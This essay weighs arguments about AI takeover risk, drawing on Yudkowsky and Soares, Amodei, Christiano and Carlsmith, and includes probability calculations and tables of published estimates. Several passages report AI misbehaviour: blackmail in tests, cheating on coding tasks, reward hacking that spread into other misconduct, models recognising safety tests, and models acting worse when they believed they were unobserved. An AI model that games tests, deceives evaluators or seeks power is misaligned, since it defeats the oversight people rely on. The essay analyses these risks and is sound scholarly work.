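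Christiano prefers a comparison with animal breeding. He thinks that carefully breeding humans to be friendly and to accept correction would probably work across the present range of human behaviour, but might break down at some level far beyond current human abilities.

These objections make "vanishingly unlikely" hard to defend, because they describe ways training could produce roughly the intended motives. They don't show that those motives would persist in situations far outside training, and even Christiano's more hopeful comparison leaves that open.

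### Is there only one try?

Engineers usually make technology safe by fixing what goes wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares think this won't work for superintelligence because of a gap between "before" and "after". Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist changes to its goals. After it, the AI must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. People can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs if a fault appears near Mars.

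In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 book review, Collier argues that this reasoning depends on a *fast takeoff*, in which AI goes rapidly from less capable than humans to far more capable. She found only two sentences about it in the book's introduction and no defence of it. If progress is continuous, she argues, people will have more than one chance to get alignment right. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff. Collier disagreed because she couldn't see how they would support certainty without it.

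However slowly AI improves, some system will be the first that could defeat humanity, and nobody will have tested an earlier system in that position. But the speed of progress affects how much people can learn from earlier tests. A pilot has never flown alone before the first solo flight, but fifty hours of lessons make that flight much safer. To conclude that the first attempt with superintelligence will almost certainly fail, defenders need to show that practice on slightly weaker systems would be nearly useless.

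Barnett and colleagues expect AI to spend time in a middle range between harmless tool and world conqueror, giving people plenty of useful practice at noticing and correcting problems. Their example of something in this range is Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't wipe out humanity either. They write that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and improved the next version.

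Yudkowsky and Soares answer the suggestion that progress may be slow with a story about people who try to enslave dragons. The dragons will roast their owners once they are grown, however long that takes. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether a slow upbringing would make one safer. The story also assumes that the dragons already want to roast people, but the dispute is partly about whether a gradual process could prevent that desire.

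Society may also change during the gradual process. In the book's fictional scenario, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, by the time it finishes training. Its makers do no real safety testing, there are no meaningful AI regulations, and nobody suspects an AI when a plague breaks out. Kraus found this implausible, and noted that each obstacle Sable gets past is also a place where people could build a better defence.

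### What would count against the theory?

Barnett and colleagues call the case for doom unfalsifiable because, in their view, Yudkowsky and Soares explain every new observation after the fact. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists AI misbehaviour as evidence for a theory of "alien drives". Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people in tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks, Grok praised Hitler's views, and ChatGPT flattered its users. Barnett and colleagues reply that cheating, flattery and antisemitism are all human behaviours.

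Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behaviour as much weaker evidence, because companies train chatbots to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues think one could dismiss any good behaviour this way. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without a specific reason.

It is reasonable to treat good and bad behaviour differently. A company trains its chatbot to be polite, so it will probably be polite whether or not the training has affected anything deeper. The company tried to prevent blackmail, so blackmail is better evidence of the limits of training. It shows that developers can't fully control their models, but not whether a model has alien purposes or has picked up human vices.

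One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay thought the difference didn't matter, because a superintelligent human could also cause a disaster by pursuing selfish aims. That is true, and it makes the danger depend less on a strange theory of AI motives. But it also makes near-certainty of catastrophe harder to justify, since many humans wouldn't kill everyone if they had the power.

Other readers defended arguments that don't rest on experiments. They said it is unreasonable to demand examples now, because some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable AI. In a separate discussion, a defender argued that falsifiability is always a comparison between theories, so if optimists and pessimists predict the same behaviour from present systems, neither theory is easier to test.

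This is a good reason to take the theory seriously, but it can't make the theory probable, because evidence that both theories predict equally well doesn't change their relative odds. Near-certainty then has to come from the argument, including the premises that reviewers say the book doesn't defend.

Collier adds a historical reason for doubt. The book presents the fact that engineers grow AI, instead of writing it line by line, as a reason to expect uncontrollable values. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write AI by hand, but he reached the same conclusion because he thought an AI's values would change drastically as it improved itself. Both reasons could be good, but if he thought hand-written AI would be just as deadly, the discovery that AI is grown can't account for much of his confidence.

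*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* describes its author as more worried about extinction after reading the book, but unconvinced. That response is sensible because the steps of the book's argument are plausible but incomplete.

### Amodei's more moderate version

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a different case for concern in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He imagines AI as a country of 50 million geniuses in a data centre, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and thinks it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He therefore mostly agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about what AI could do, but disagrees with them about how likely it is to try to take over.

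In Amodei's description of the usual argument, an AI trained on many tasks learns that gaining power helps with nearly all of them, then applies that lesson to the real world at humanity's expense. He objects that proponents mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof. He says they assume that an AI has a single, narrow goal and pursues it "in a clean, consequentialist manner". Anthropic's researchers have found that models are messier than this. In his account, models learn a wide range of humanlike characters from human writing, and later training mostly selects among them. Developers can also teach a model how to do a task, so it doesn't have to work out every method from the result it wants.

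Amodei is still worried, and he adopts what he calls a "more moderate and more robust version" of the pessimists' position. It starts from the observation that models develop strange behaviour for many reasons. Some of this behaviour will be destructive, and some will be focused and persistent, especially as developers train AI for longer projects. A very capable AI that combined these qualities could threaten humanity. For example, it might learn from science fiction that AIs rebel, decide that humans deserve to die because they eat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it has to defeat everyone else.

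One of Anthropic's experiments shows that an AI can go wrong in an odd way that people would not have predicted from the usefulness of power. Researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. After cheating, Claude seemed to decide that it was a bad person and began to misbehave in other ways. The researchers fixed this by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, explaining that this would help them understand the tasks. Claude could then cheat and still think of itself as good.

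Amodei concludes that misalignment is a real risk with a measurable probability, but he denies that it is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles". His argument uses the planning premise and the claim that developers have poor control over AI, without assuming a maximizer. It doesn't establish what the probability is. Estimating it would require knowing how often strange behaviour persists, how often it is destructive, and how often developers miss it.

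Developers may miss a lot of bad behavior in testing. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests. A test model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings to make it believe that it was not being evaluated. These findings support Yudkowsky and Soares's warning that success before the gap may not carry over, and make it hard to be confident that the risk is small.

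Amodei's critics said he had attacked a position that nobody held. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called it a straw man and quoted Yudkowsky's answer that the number of things an AI wants is irrelevant. A superintelligence that wants paperclips and staples is as dangerous as one that wants only paperclips, and so is one that wants a hundred things. Byrnes gives a similar example in the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. An AI with the utility function

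U = log(log(staples)) + log(log(paperclips))

would divide its time between staples and paperclips forever, and humans would gain nothing from its broader interests.

This is a good answer to the claim that pessimists assume a *single* goal. But Amodei also questioned whether models pursue their goals by working backwards from results. *AI agents have contextual utility functions* calls an agent "monomaniacal" if it always wants the same thing or things, and attributes the most extreme predictions about AI to the assumption that agents will be like this. By this definition, an agent that wants the same hundred things in every task is still monomaniacal, unlike one whose wants change from task to task. Yudkowsky's answer covers the agent with a hundred lasting wants. His example is an agent whose utility function gives each product a weight, but the restated argument was supposed to work without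 assuming that kind of agent.

Mowshowitz also argues that an AI needn't be a consequentialist to seek power. An AI that tried to be virtuous might think it good to become more powerful, and one that followed rules might seek power within them. He expects the psychological complexity of present models to disappear as their limitations do. The point about virtue and rules is plausible, but it supports only the weaker prediction that such an AI might seek some power, as an honest official might seek promotion without planning a coup. As Thorstad argued, defenders need to show that AI would pursue power to the point of catastrophe, and an AI that followed a rule against taking over would not do that.

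### Trained habits or reasoning about results?

In a forum discussion of Amodei's essay, one critic argued that instrumental convergence is a fact about the world, observable in markets, biology, computer security and many other kinds of competition. In the critic's view, if present AI doesn't seek power, that only shows it isn't very powerful yet, and an AI that never developed this tendency wouldn't be capable enough to do what people want from it.

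A reader who defended Amodei answered by describing two programming agents. One reasons about which actions are most likely to get the software written, and notices that taking over the world is one of them. The other has what the reader called "shaped cognition", meaning that training has taught it to do the kinds of things that produce good code. It can follow the argument for taking over the world, and even agree that the argument is sound, and still go on writing code. People often respond this way to clever arguments.

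The reader thought human behaviour supports both sides. People couldn't have reached the moon without reasoning about results. But experts in established fields usually see the right move at once because of long practice, while novices try to work everything out and make more mistakes. It seemed to the reader that language models rely mainly on trained habits and might continue to do so as they improve. But the reader said this argument wasn't strong enough to justify building a very powerful AI.

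Current models do respond somewhat to the consequences of their outputs. Changing Lanes' *Book Review*, on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes an Anthropic experiment in which models graded transcripts. The models gave the same transcripts positive grades about 74% of the time when told that a negative grade would lead to punishment for the author, but 3% of the time when told that a positive grade would. The reviewer moved somewhat towards the book's position but called this behaviour "not yet a goal".

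The experiment shows that a trained habit can include looking ahead. The models skewed their grades because of what would happen to the author after the task. But they seem to have done it to spare the author, so the result fits Amodei's picture of humanlike motives at least as well as it fits a drive for power.

The critic replied that people learn more about the power of consequentialist reasoning from fierce competition, with large rewards and few rules, than from ordinary human experts. Another participant quoted Yudkowsky's view that the danger lies in the world itself. If killing the programmers would lead to more paperclips, that is true whatever kind of AI is doing the planning.

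However, an AI's plans aren't picked at random from all the plans that would work, because training affects which plans it thinks of and which it rejects. Yudkowsky argues that training can correct an AI's false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions. Bad values may go uncorrected, because an AI that has them may still behave perfectly in every situation that training covers. Training could therefore improve an AI's abilities across a much wider range of situations than it improves its motives. This is a good reason to distrust an AI's motives in a new situation, but it doesn't show that they are probably bad.

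### Someone else will build it

Amodei's critic also argued that even if one company builds a capable AI that doesn't seek power, someone else can build a stronger one that does, probably with less effort. This argument doesn't require every powerful AI to be dangerous.

Byrnes defends a version of this in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. He again contrasts AI that imitates people, and picks up their decency, with AI that searches for actions that achieve its goals. In the second kind, a rule against lying becomes a rule against getting caught. Byrnes thinks only the second kind could invent whole new sciences without human help, and that the market for such AI is worth a quadrillion dollars. He therefore expects developers to keep working until they have it.

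Some readers suggested that developers could repeat an AI's character training as it learned new things. Byrnes answered that character training works because people who write that they will be honest usually are. He argued that if everyone on the internet who promised honesty then told a lie, the same training would produce an AI that lies. He expects the method to work less well as an AI learns less from human writing and more from its own discoveries.

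Another reader thought that humans and cooperative AIs might recognize ruthless AIs and refuse to deal with them. Byrnes replied that he expects *all* superintelligent AIs to be ruthless by default, and that a clever one would cooperate as long as doing so served its goals. He accepted that the outcome might change if AIs could read one another's minds.

The reader who defended Amodei correctly noted that competition is a separate argument from the one Amodei was criticizing. The competition argument is a prediction about what people will do, and it depends on three further premises: that seeking power makes an AI much more capable, that someone will build such an AI despite the danger, and that earlier and safer systems won't be able to stop it.

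Amodei accepts much of the second premise. He writes that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast, and that authoritarian countries would continue even if every democracy stopped. Yudkowsky and Soares think governments could still use a treaty to monitor advanced chips and prevent powerful AI from being built. Amodei is less hopeful than they are about stopping AI, but he still thinks humanity is more likely to survive it.

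A safety researcher who considered takeover fairly likely, though far from certain, gave another reason to doubt Amodei's optimism. AI may soon do most AI research, and could then become vastly more capable than humans within a few years. The researcher doubted that current safety methods would work on such systems, or that experience with present models would reveal much about them. But safety methods might also improve very quickly if AI did safety research too. The probability of catastrophe then depends largely on whether AI capabilities or safety methods improve faster, which can't be inferred from the planning premise.

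There is a strong policy argument for making AI companies prove that their AI is safe, but a company's failure to do so doesn't make catastrophe probable. Some defenders think Amodei is asking for the wrong kind of proof. Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz quotes, complained that AI companies expect critics to prove that a project will destroy the world, when the companies should have to show that it won't. The Argument's reviewer explains Yudkowsky's attitude with the example of a plane that has an even chance of crashing. Anyone sensible would ground it before investigating further, and most people would ground it at 5% too.

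### Required steps and repeated chances

Simple arithmetic shows how much certainty each side needs. Suppose that a takeover requires four steps. An AI acquires a lasting goal that conflicts with human interests, a takeover serves that goal better than cooperation does, people fail to notice and correct the problem in time, and the attempt succeeds. The probability of all four is

P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × P(4 | 1, 2 and 3),

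where each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

If every step has a probability of 0.9, the result is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so even people who find each step very likely should be far from certain that this kind of takeover will happen. If every step has a probability of 0.5, the result is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Yudkowsky once put a journalist's chance of dying because of AI at 99.5%, which would require each step to have a probability of almost 99.9%. A single step with a probability of 0.5 would limit the total to 50% or less, however certain the others were.

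The calculation can also underestimate the risk, because the steps may have a common cause. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is very hard or easy, and that each of the four steps has a probability of 0.9 if it is very hard and 0.1 if it is easy. Each step then has an overall probability of 0.5, but the probability of all four is 0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴, or about 33%. Multiplying the overall probabilities would give only 6%, because it ignores the fact that each step makes the next more likely. The four steps also describe only one route to catastrophe, and Amodei's examples suggest that there are others.

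In the competition argument, a small risk repeated across many AI systems becomes a large one. Suppose that each powerful system has a 6% chance of being dangerous, meaning that it would try to seize control if it could, and that the chances are independent. The probability that twenty such systems are all safe is 0.94²⁰, or about 29%, so there is a 71% chance that at least one is dangerous.

Whether the systems fail independently matters a great deal. Amodei points out that companies use similar training methods, which may fail in similar ways, and that many systems may derive from a few underlying models. If the twenty systems were all copies of one model, they might all be safe or all be dangerous, and the chance of having at least one dangerous system would still be 6%. In a more realistic, intermediate case, there might be a 10% chance that the industry's methods are badly flawed. Each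 system would then have a 51% chance of being dangerous, and otherwise a 1% chance. Each system's overall chance would still be 6%.

| How the twenty systems' risks are related | Chance that at least one is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Independent | 71% |
| Partly shared, as in the intermediate case | 26% |
| All safe or all dangerous | 6% |

Shared flaws make it less likely that at least one system is dangerous. But if one is, many of the others probably are too, and people can't rely on them for protection.

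The 71% figure is a probability of catastrophe only if one dangerous system is enough to cause it. Suppose instead that each dangerous system, acting alone, has a one-in-ten chance of overcoming people and the other AIs. If the risks are independent, the probability that at least one of the twenty systems succeeds falls to about 11%. With a hundred systems instead of twenty, it would be about 45%. Amodei doubts that good systems would always be an adequate defence, since some technologies favour the attacker. For example, it may be much easier to release a deadly virus than to protect everyone from it.

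## How have published probability estimates moved?

If someone fears AI partly because they think it will be an expected-utility maximizer, giving up that belief should make them less afraid. This is hard to check using published probabilities of catastrophe. Many people in this debate have published one, but few have given two for the same event, and those who have usually changed their minds about something else between the two estimates.

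### A number for every step

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith gave the most explicit calculation and aimed to avoid relying on "utility function maximization". His version has six premises about what will happen by 2070, and he gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true. Two years later, a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, judged the same premises.

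| Premise | Carlsmith, April 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build AI with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness | 65% | 80% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| 3. AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
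| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically lowers the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied together | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith rounded the product of his six premise probabilities to 5%. He called this a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for such cases. Low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood.

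Premises 3, 4 and 5 concern what AI would do with its abilities. Thorstad argues that the leading case for the third and fourth relies on instrumental convergence, and that the fifth needs his strongest version of it, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. If the other three premises keep Carlsmith's values, they multiply to 49.4%, and the total is

0.494 × P(3) × P(4) × P(5).

Halving the probabilities of all three power-seeking premises cuts the total from 5.1% to 0.6%. Raising each to 80% brings the total to 25%. Even if all three were certain, the total would be 49%, because Carlsmith wasn't sure that people would be able to build such AI by 2070 or would have strong reasons to.

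In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he gave no reasons. If he had become certain of the first premise and changed nothing else, his estimate would have risen to only 7.9%. Becoming certain of the second as well would have raised it to 9.9%. So unless he also became almost certain of the sixth, he must have grown more worried about what AI would do once people had built it, or about routes to catastrophe outside the six premises. Shorter timelines may have contributed indirectly, since they leave less time to solve the technical problems.

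Carlsmith became more worried without bringing utility maximization back into the argument. But he had already left it out in 2021, so his two estimates don't show how dropping it affects someone's level of concern.

### The same premises, judged by other people

*Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects the outside reviews of the report that Open Philanthropy requested, with some later ones added in 2022 and 2023. Twelve reviewers gave overall estimates, which ranged from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares). The median was just under 3%.

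So people can accept the structure of Carlsmith's argument and still disagree about the overall probability by a factor of millions. It is also hard to tell from an overall estimate which premise someone doubts. The last column below uses each reviewer's own figures for the three power-seeking premises and Carlsmith's for the rest. It leaves out two anonymous reviewers and Soares, who grouped the premises differently.

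| Reviewer | Own overall estimate | Carlsmith's total with the reviewer's power-seeking premises |
|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.00007% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| David Wallace | 2% | 11% |
| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% | 4.9% |
| Neel Nanda | 9% | 14% |
| Ben Levinstein | 12% | 13% |
| Eli Lifland | 30% | 27% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 65% | 32% |

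Wallace's overall estimate was 2%, lower than Carlsmith's, because he gave only a 10% chance that people would be able to build the kind of AI in question by 2070. He was about twice as worried as Carlsmith about power-seeking, so his low estimate doesn't reflect doubt about instrumental convergence.

Aschenbrenner gave the same figures as Carlsmith for the third and fourth premises. The two differed mainly because Aschenbrenner expected such AI later, thought people would find it easier to correct AI that sought power, and thought the values of any AI they failed to correct would probably be only slightly wrong, or might even be better than people's. Aschenbrenner therefore put the fifth premise at 20% and the sixth at 50%, about half of Carlsmith's figures. Aschenbrenner also thought the danger depended on either a very sudden jump in AI abilities or many AIs deceiving people in a coordinated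 way for a long time, and the report's more general argument seemed to him to need one of these additions. This is an objection that the argument is missing an inference, and Aschenbrenner's low estimate is consistent with it.

Thorstad and Garfinkel both questioned the case for instrumental convergence, and gave the two lowest estimates of any named reviewers. This is the best sign in the reviews that doubts about the step from planning to power-seeking go with lower estimates, but the reviewers also differed in other ways. Levinstein, who pointed out that humans aren't especially power-seeking, still gave an estimate of 12%.

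Shah, whose criticism of coherence theorems appeared in 2018, also tried the exercise. He wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that his figures gave 3%, but that he had probably given the fourth premise too low a probability and would now say about 4%. He thought he differed from Carlsmith mainly because he was more hopeful about remedies. Both estimates came after his criticism, so they don't show whether it made him less worried.

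### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that number "much too low". One of his complaints was that a chain of premises tends to produce a low overall estimate, because people are reluctant to give any single step a probability near 100% and struggle to fully imagine that all the earlier steps have happened. He preferred to ask how many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

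Kokotajlo had a similar worry. His six figures multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% as his overall estimate. The superforecasters' figures multiply to 0.2%, but they put the probability that all six premises were true at 1%. Carlsmith tried to check his answer by cutting the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to 4.6%, close to his original total. But he had deliberately kept his answers consistent, so the agreement is only a weak check.

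Soares was also pessimistic for reasons that don't depend on how AI makes decisions. He expected governments and companies to respond so incompetently that humanity would probably fail even if alignment was not very hard. Someone who thinks this can lose a good deal of confidence in the maximizer predictions without becoming much more hopeful.

The superforecasters' figures, which Carlsmith discusses in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), show more precisely where the disagreement lies. Multiplying the probabilities of the first four premises gives the chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, which is 14% on Carlsmith's figures and 10% on the superforecasters'. The chance that this happens and humanity then permanently loses power is 5.4% on his figures and 0.5% on theirs. So they nearly agreed on the chance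 that AI would seek some power and do great harm, but differed about tenfold on the chance that humanity would lose control entirely. Critics of the restated argument tend to object to the same step, from predicting some power-seeking to predicting unlimited power-seeking. But the superforecasters may have had different reasons, such as more faith in people's ability to respond.

The forecasters also doubted that permanently losing power would be an existential catastrophe, giving this a 40% probability, compared with Carlsmith's 95%. He thought this question was largely about ethics and saw less reason to defer to forecasters on it. Using his 95% would have raised the product of their estimates from 0.2% to 0.5%.

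Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the forecasters' view. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he was unsure how well their skill carried over to distant events, and he already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. But he acknowledged that high numbers from them would have made him more confident, so to be consistent he had to become at least slightly less confident when their numbers weren't high. He didn't give a new estimate to replace his earlier one of more than 10%.

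The same forecasters gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200, assuming that people build artificial general intelligence by 2070. This estimate is six times their overall figure of 1% because it covers 130 more years and includes that assumption, not because they had become more pessimistic.

### Christiano's numbers

In March 2023, Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* listed Paul Christiano at 10–20% in a discussion of human extinction. Later that year, Christiano published a breakdown that put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, which *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* turns into charts. He gave a 15% chance that systems built by humans take over, and a 7% chance that those systems don't but smarter AI they build later does.

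In the same breakdown, Christiano gave an 11% chance that a takeover kills most humans and a 46% chance that humanity somehow irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. A journalist could have reported his "probability of doom" as 11%, 22% or 46% without misquoting him. He warned that the numbers were very imprecise and that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next.

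Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano 2026) put the risk of irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. In November, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he warned of a "high risk" of takeover within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells 2026), he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would control what happens on Earth, and that people would be as unable to stop them as one person is to stop the US military. A week later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was nearer 10% than 1% (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

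These figures look like a steep rise, but the horizon has changed. The 2023 figure of 22% had no calendar date, though Christiano thought nearly all of that risk would fall within ten years of building powerful AI. Suppose he still believed in September 2026 that the eventual risk was 22%. He could give 15% for the next three years as long as he put the risk after that, if humanity got through them, at about 8%:

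0.15 + 0.85 × 0.08 ≈ 0.22.

So he may simply have come to expect the danger sooner.

The estimates that assume nobody makes much effort to prevent a takeover fit this reading. In 2023 Christiano gave about a 50% chance that systems built by humans would take over if people made no such effort. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in the Toronto lectures he compared the risk to a coin flip if people developed AI as fast and as easily as they could. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) says the estimate covers three years and assumes AI companies take no proactive steps. The number barely changed, but in 2026 it covered a much shorter period. The conditions aren't identical, and Christiano had said in 2023 that "no effort" was hard to define.

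His reasons for the change also concern speed and evidence. In September he argued that AI might soon automate AI research and improve extremely fast, that companies train agents to maximize reward, and that recent incidents suggested this training could lead AI to undermine human control. In November he called the previous three to six months "extremely alarming" (quoted in Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). He changed his view partly because AI had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

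None of this contradicts Christiano's complaint that Soares had equivocated about wanting, because Christiano already thought then that powerful AI would probably want something like reward. His view of how AI will progress has changed more. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) says he long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually. He now gives more weight to a rapid takeoff, which Collier thought Yudkowsky and Soares needed to assume. So he was relying more on a strong premise as his short-term estimates rose, whereas critics of the restatement are interested in the reverse case.

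### Other estimates, and what they measure

In September 2026, Hubinger, who developed the deceptive alignment scenario and now leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated the chance of AI killing all humans. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, gives his estimate as 10% without proper safeguards and reports that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) gives it as more than 10% within the next decade.

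Hubinger's estimate can't be ranked as more or less optimistic than Christiano's 15% over three years, because Hubinger was estimating the chance that everyone dies and Christiano the chance that people lose control. In 2023 Christiano thought that about half of his takeover risk involved most humans dying within ten years of building powerful AI. If he still thought so in September 2026, his 15% would imply a chance of about 7% or 8% of a takeover in the next three years that leads to most people's deaths. Even that figure isn't directly comparable with Hubinger's, which is for everyone dying.

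The table sets out the main dated estimates. "Catastrophe" means an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI.

| Who and when | Event | Horizon | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, April 2021 | Catastrophe | By 2070 | None | About 5% |
| Shah, 2021 | Catastrophe | By 2070 | None | 3%, then about 4% |
| Soares, 2021 | Catastrophe | By 2070 | None | More than 77% |
| Carlsmith, May 2022 | Catastrophe | By 2070 | None | More than 10% |
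| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | Human extinction, as reported | Not given | Not given | More than 90% |
| Christiano, March 2023 | Human extinction, as reported | Not given | Not given | 10–20% |
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | Mostly within 10 years of powerful AI | Realistic efforts to prevent it | 22% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Takeover by AI that humans build | Not given | No effort to prevent it | About 50% |
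| Superforecasters, May 2023 | Catastrophe | By 2070 | None | 1% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | 1 year; 3 years | None | 4%; 15% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | No proper safeguards, as reported | More than 10% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | None | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | 3 years | Companies take no proactive steps | Near 50% |
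| Christiano, November 2026 | Death, enslavement or serious disruption from misaligned AI | 1 year | None | Maybe 20% |

The most comparable estimates are Christiano's 4% in September 2026 and roughly 10% in November. Both are one-year estimates for very similar events, and he attributed the change to what had happened in AI.

Yudkowsky's estimates have hardly moved in the years with available figures. In 2021 he told Ngo that humanity was more than an order of magnitude away from surviving, and in 2023 Astral Codex Ten placed him above 90%. He restated the argument in terms of planning but never gave up expected utility, so his steady estimate isn't evidence that he dropped a premise and ignored the consequences. The thesis of his 2025 book with Soares assumes that someone builds superintelligence with current methods, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier estimates. Soares's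 figure of more than 77% included a 15% chance that nobody would be able to build the relevant AI by 2070. Without that allowance, it would have been about 90%.

Astral Codex Ten's list also put MacAskill at 3%, the average person working on alignment at about 30%, and the median machine learning researcher in Grace's survey at 5–10%. Grace's 2022 essay and Ngo's conversations with Yudkowsky examine which steps of the argument follow, but neither gives estimates from before and after a premise changed.

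### What would an unchanged estimate show?

None of these cases isolates the effect of adopting weaker premises. To isolate it, someone would have to give a probability while relying on utility maximization, then stop relying on it and give a new probability for the same event, horizon and conditions, without learning anything else important. Shah's correction from 3% to 4% is the clearest example of an estimate changing because of a premise, since he changed one figure and left the others alone. But he had become more confident in the premise, and hadn't replaced it with a weaker one.

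People who rely on weaker, more cautious premises often give lower estimates. In the early 2020s, for example, Carlsmith's and Shah's estimates were far below Yudkowsky's. This doesn't show that the premises led to the lower estimates, since people who already think catastrophe is unlikely may prefer such premises.

Suppose a researcher did drop the maximizer premise and kept the same estimate. Let *M* be the claim that very capable AI will be an expected-utility maximizer, and *C* be catastrophe. Then

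P(*C*) = P(*M*) × P(*C* | *M*) + P(not *M*) × P(*C* | not *M*).

Suppose the researcher is initially 90% sure of *M*, and thinks catastrophe is 95% likely if *M* is true and 25% likely if it is false. The overall probability of catastrophe is then 0.855 + 0.025, or 88%. If critics persuade the researcher that *M* is only 50% likely, the overall probability should fall to 0.475 + 0.125, or 60%.

To stay at 88%, the researcher would have to raise the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 81% for an AI that isn't a maximizer. That could be reasonable given a new argument, such as evidence that training produces reward-seeking agents. Without one, the researcher has kept a conclusion that lost much of its support.

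Suppose a second researcher had always thought catastrophe 88% likely, whether or not *M* was true. This researcher could lose all confidence in *M* and rightly keep the same estimate. Carlsmith's position is similar, though his probabilities are much lower. He knew that some people thought the arguments for AI risk had drifted over the years, but he wrote that for him the basic idea had stayed fairly constant: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and with the wrong objectives they might have reasons to disempower humans.

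The total alone isn't enough to distinguish these two researchers. Someone has to ask each of them how likely catastrophe would be if AI planned superbly but wasn't a maximizer, and ask again after they change their minds about *M*. The answer matters most for people who are nearly certain of catastrophe. Yudkowsky once put a journalist's chance of dying because of AI at 99.5%. Anyone who gives catastrophe that probability but gives *M* only even odds must think that an AI that isn't a maximizer would be at least 99% likely to cause catastrophe.
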